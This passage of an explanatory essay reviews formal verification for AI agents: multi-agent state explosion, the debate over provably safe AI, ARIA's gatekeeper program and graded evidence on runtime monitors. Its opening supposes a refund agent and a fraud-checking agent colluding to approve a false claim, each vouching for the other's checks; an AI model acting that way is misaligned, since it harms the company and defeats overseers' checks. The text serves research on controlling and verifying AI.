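If every agent uses the same checkpoint, and the checkpoint handles requests one at a time, the proof of the refund cap covers any number of agents because their requests form one longer sequence. Other questions become much harder, such as whether a refund agent and a fraud-checking agent could together approve a false claim, with each relying on the other's statement that it had checked the evidence.

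Checking the agents separately won't answer this, and combining them multiplies their states. Ten agents with ten states each have ten billion joint states. Dantas and colleagues explain that the problem can also fall into a harder complexity class. For a single agent's model, checking certain temporal rules takes time polynomial in the model's size. For several agents running together, the same task is PSPACE-complete in the size of their combined description, and no polynomial-time method is known for PSPACE-complete problems.

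A more ambitious question is what a group of agents can force to happen, whatever the others do. Alternating-time temporal logic can express such questions, but they are undecidable when agents remember everything they have seen and can't see one another's full state. Language-model agents are usually in this situation because they don't observe each other's internal reasoning. The two studies of multi-agent verification in the review avoid this undecidability by treating the whole system as one machine.

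Long plans also make the number of states explode, even with one agent. If a rule depends on which of 40 records the agent has read, those records alone give 2⁴⁰ combinations, or about a trillion states. Dantas and colleagues report that the verified systems in their review handled plans of 5 to 30 actions, while a realistic software repair may need hundreds.

This limit applies to searching all possible futures. It doesn't affect a monitor that follows one trace or an inductive proof. AgentVerify describes checking recorded traces of up to 10,000 steps as practical. With an inductive proof, a company can often replace a question about the whole plan with a condition that every step must preserve, if it can find one that is strong enough.

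### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to cover much more than tool calls. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that proof is the only reliable way to control an AI more capable than people, because even a very intelligent system can't do what is mathematically impossible. They add that checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so a powerful but untrusted AI could write the proof and a small trusted program could check it.

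Because large networks are difficult to verify, they also propose extracting the method a network has learned, rewriting it as ordinary code and verifying the code instead. At the time of the proposal, researchers had extracted such methods only from small networks trained on simple tasks.

Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) set out a more general framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

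- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The world model for the refund cap is little more than a ledger and a list of payment tools, whereas the world model for an AI that designs medicines would have to represent the human body.

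Andrew Dickson's main objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is that a proof concerns symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. The threats that worry people most involve biology and human behavior, which nobody can model in enough detail, and nobody can measure the starting conditions precisely. Dickson also points out that guarantees about machines are harder to transfer than proofs about code. A proof about a program holds for every identical copy, but someone has to inspect each physical device, and its condition may change afterward.

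Roman Yampolskiy (2017) objected earlier, in *What Are the Ultimate Limits to Computational Techniques*, that a verifier can contain errors, so it needs verifying too, and so does whatever verifies it. This is a good argument against absolute certainty, but it is weaker when the proof checker is small enough for many people to examine.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that every guarantee depends on the world model. They reply that the model can allow for a range of outcomes instead of predicting exactly what will happen, as an engineer does when designing a bridge for heavier loads than it should ever carry. Tegmark and Omohundro also choose examples that need little physics, such as chips that won't run a program without cryptographic permission.

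This reply works where a cautious model is possible and still leaves the AI useful. But the chance that the model is wrong limits how much assurance the proof gives. Suppose a proof puts the risk of an accident at one in a million, and there is a 1% chance that reality falls outside the model. The overall risk could then be slightly more than 1%, and a stronger proof would barely change it. A company can reduce that 1% for a ledger by testing its payment system, but no comparable test exists for the effects of a new molecule on millions of people before it is released.

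The labor of writing proofs is a weaker objection to formal verification than it was in 2024. Moon and Varshney cite Dalrymple and colleagues as saying that this work was a missing piece of guaranteed safe AI, and they used language models to write the proofs for a small agent framework. AI also helps build the verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 network-verification competition, took two months to create with Claude Code. These advances make proofs less work to write, but they don't make a model of the human body more accurate.

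Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program directed by Dalrymple, to test the idea in practice. The program aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that helps to build a world model and checks other AI systems against it before they act in areas such as electricity grids. Its early funding supported work on the mathematics of such models. A gatekeeper that ran part of a real grid, with a record of how often its model was wrong, would answer Dickson's objection for grids, though not for biology, whereas theory and software tools would not answer it at all.

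### How strong the evidence is

Experiments have to show whether the more modest methods for agents work in practice. Dantas and colleagues rated the evidence for nine main claims using GRADE, a system from medicine with four levels (High, Moderate, Low and Very Low).

| Claim | Evidence | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | 16 agents, 2,000 test cases | Moderate |
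| Over 90% of models' temporal-logic formulas are grammatical | at least four studies | Moderate |
| Models' translations into a planning language are correct 24.8% to 34.2% of the time | one benchmark | Very Low |
| Runtime enforcement achieves 100% conformance in closed domains | two studies | Very Low |
| Graph checks find structural defects in under a second | one study, 18 workflows | Very Low |
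| A probabilistic monitor warns up to 15.84 seconds ahead without false alarms | one study, two domains | Very Low |
| Enforcement lowers the safe success rate | one study | Very Low |
| Self-criticism improves a model's plans by about 20% | one study | Very Low |
| A method using Dafny completes 86% of proofs on a benchmark | one study | Very Low |

"Very Low" means that larger studies would probably find a substantially different figure, not that the claim is false. Neither of the two better-supported claims shows that verification makes agents safer, because one is about how unsafe agents are and the other is about grammar.

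The ratings may even be generous. Dantas and colleagues started each claim at High and lowered it for weaknesses, whereas GRADE normally starts observational studies at Low. They say readers who prefer the stricter rule should lower every rating by one level. The review also missed 11 relevant papers. One person did the original screening, and three of the authors found the missing papers in a later check. They all agreed that three of the 38 included studies didn't meet the criteria.

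AgentVerify reports precise percentages from tests on only 15 artificial scenarios. The version that analyzes a trace after the run scored 86.67%, compared with 80.00% for simple conditions checked before and after each action. That gap is equivalent to one scenario and was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.43). The version that works during the run scored 6.67%, compared with 46.67% for a monitor with handwritten rules, because many violations took more steps than it could track.

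The developers also tested a "neural verifier", a small language model trained to label traces as safe or unsafe. It scored 13.33%, and they conclude from this that verifying large networks directly is currently intractable. The score does not support that conclusion because the system computed no bounds on any network, as they acknowledge in their list of limitations. The conclusion may well be right, but the evidence for it is how much computation network verification requires. Dantas and colleagues place AgentVerify among the 12 studies with a high risk of bias.

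These grades apply to measurements, not theorems. The proof of the refund cap won't become more certain if another laboratory repeats it. But the tests of everything the proof assumes or leaves out do need repeating. These include tests of whether the formula matches the company's policy, whether every payment passes the checkpoint and whether customers still get the refunds they are owed.
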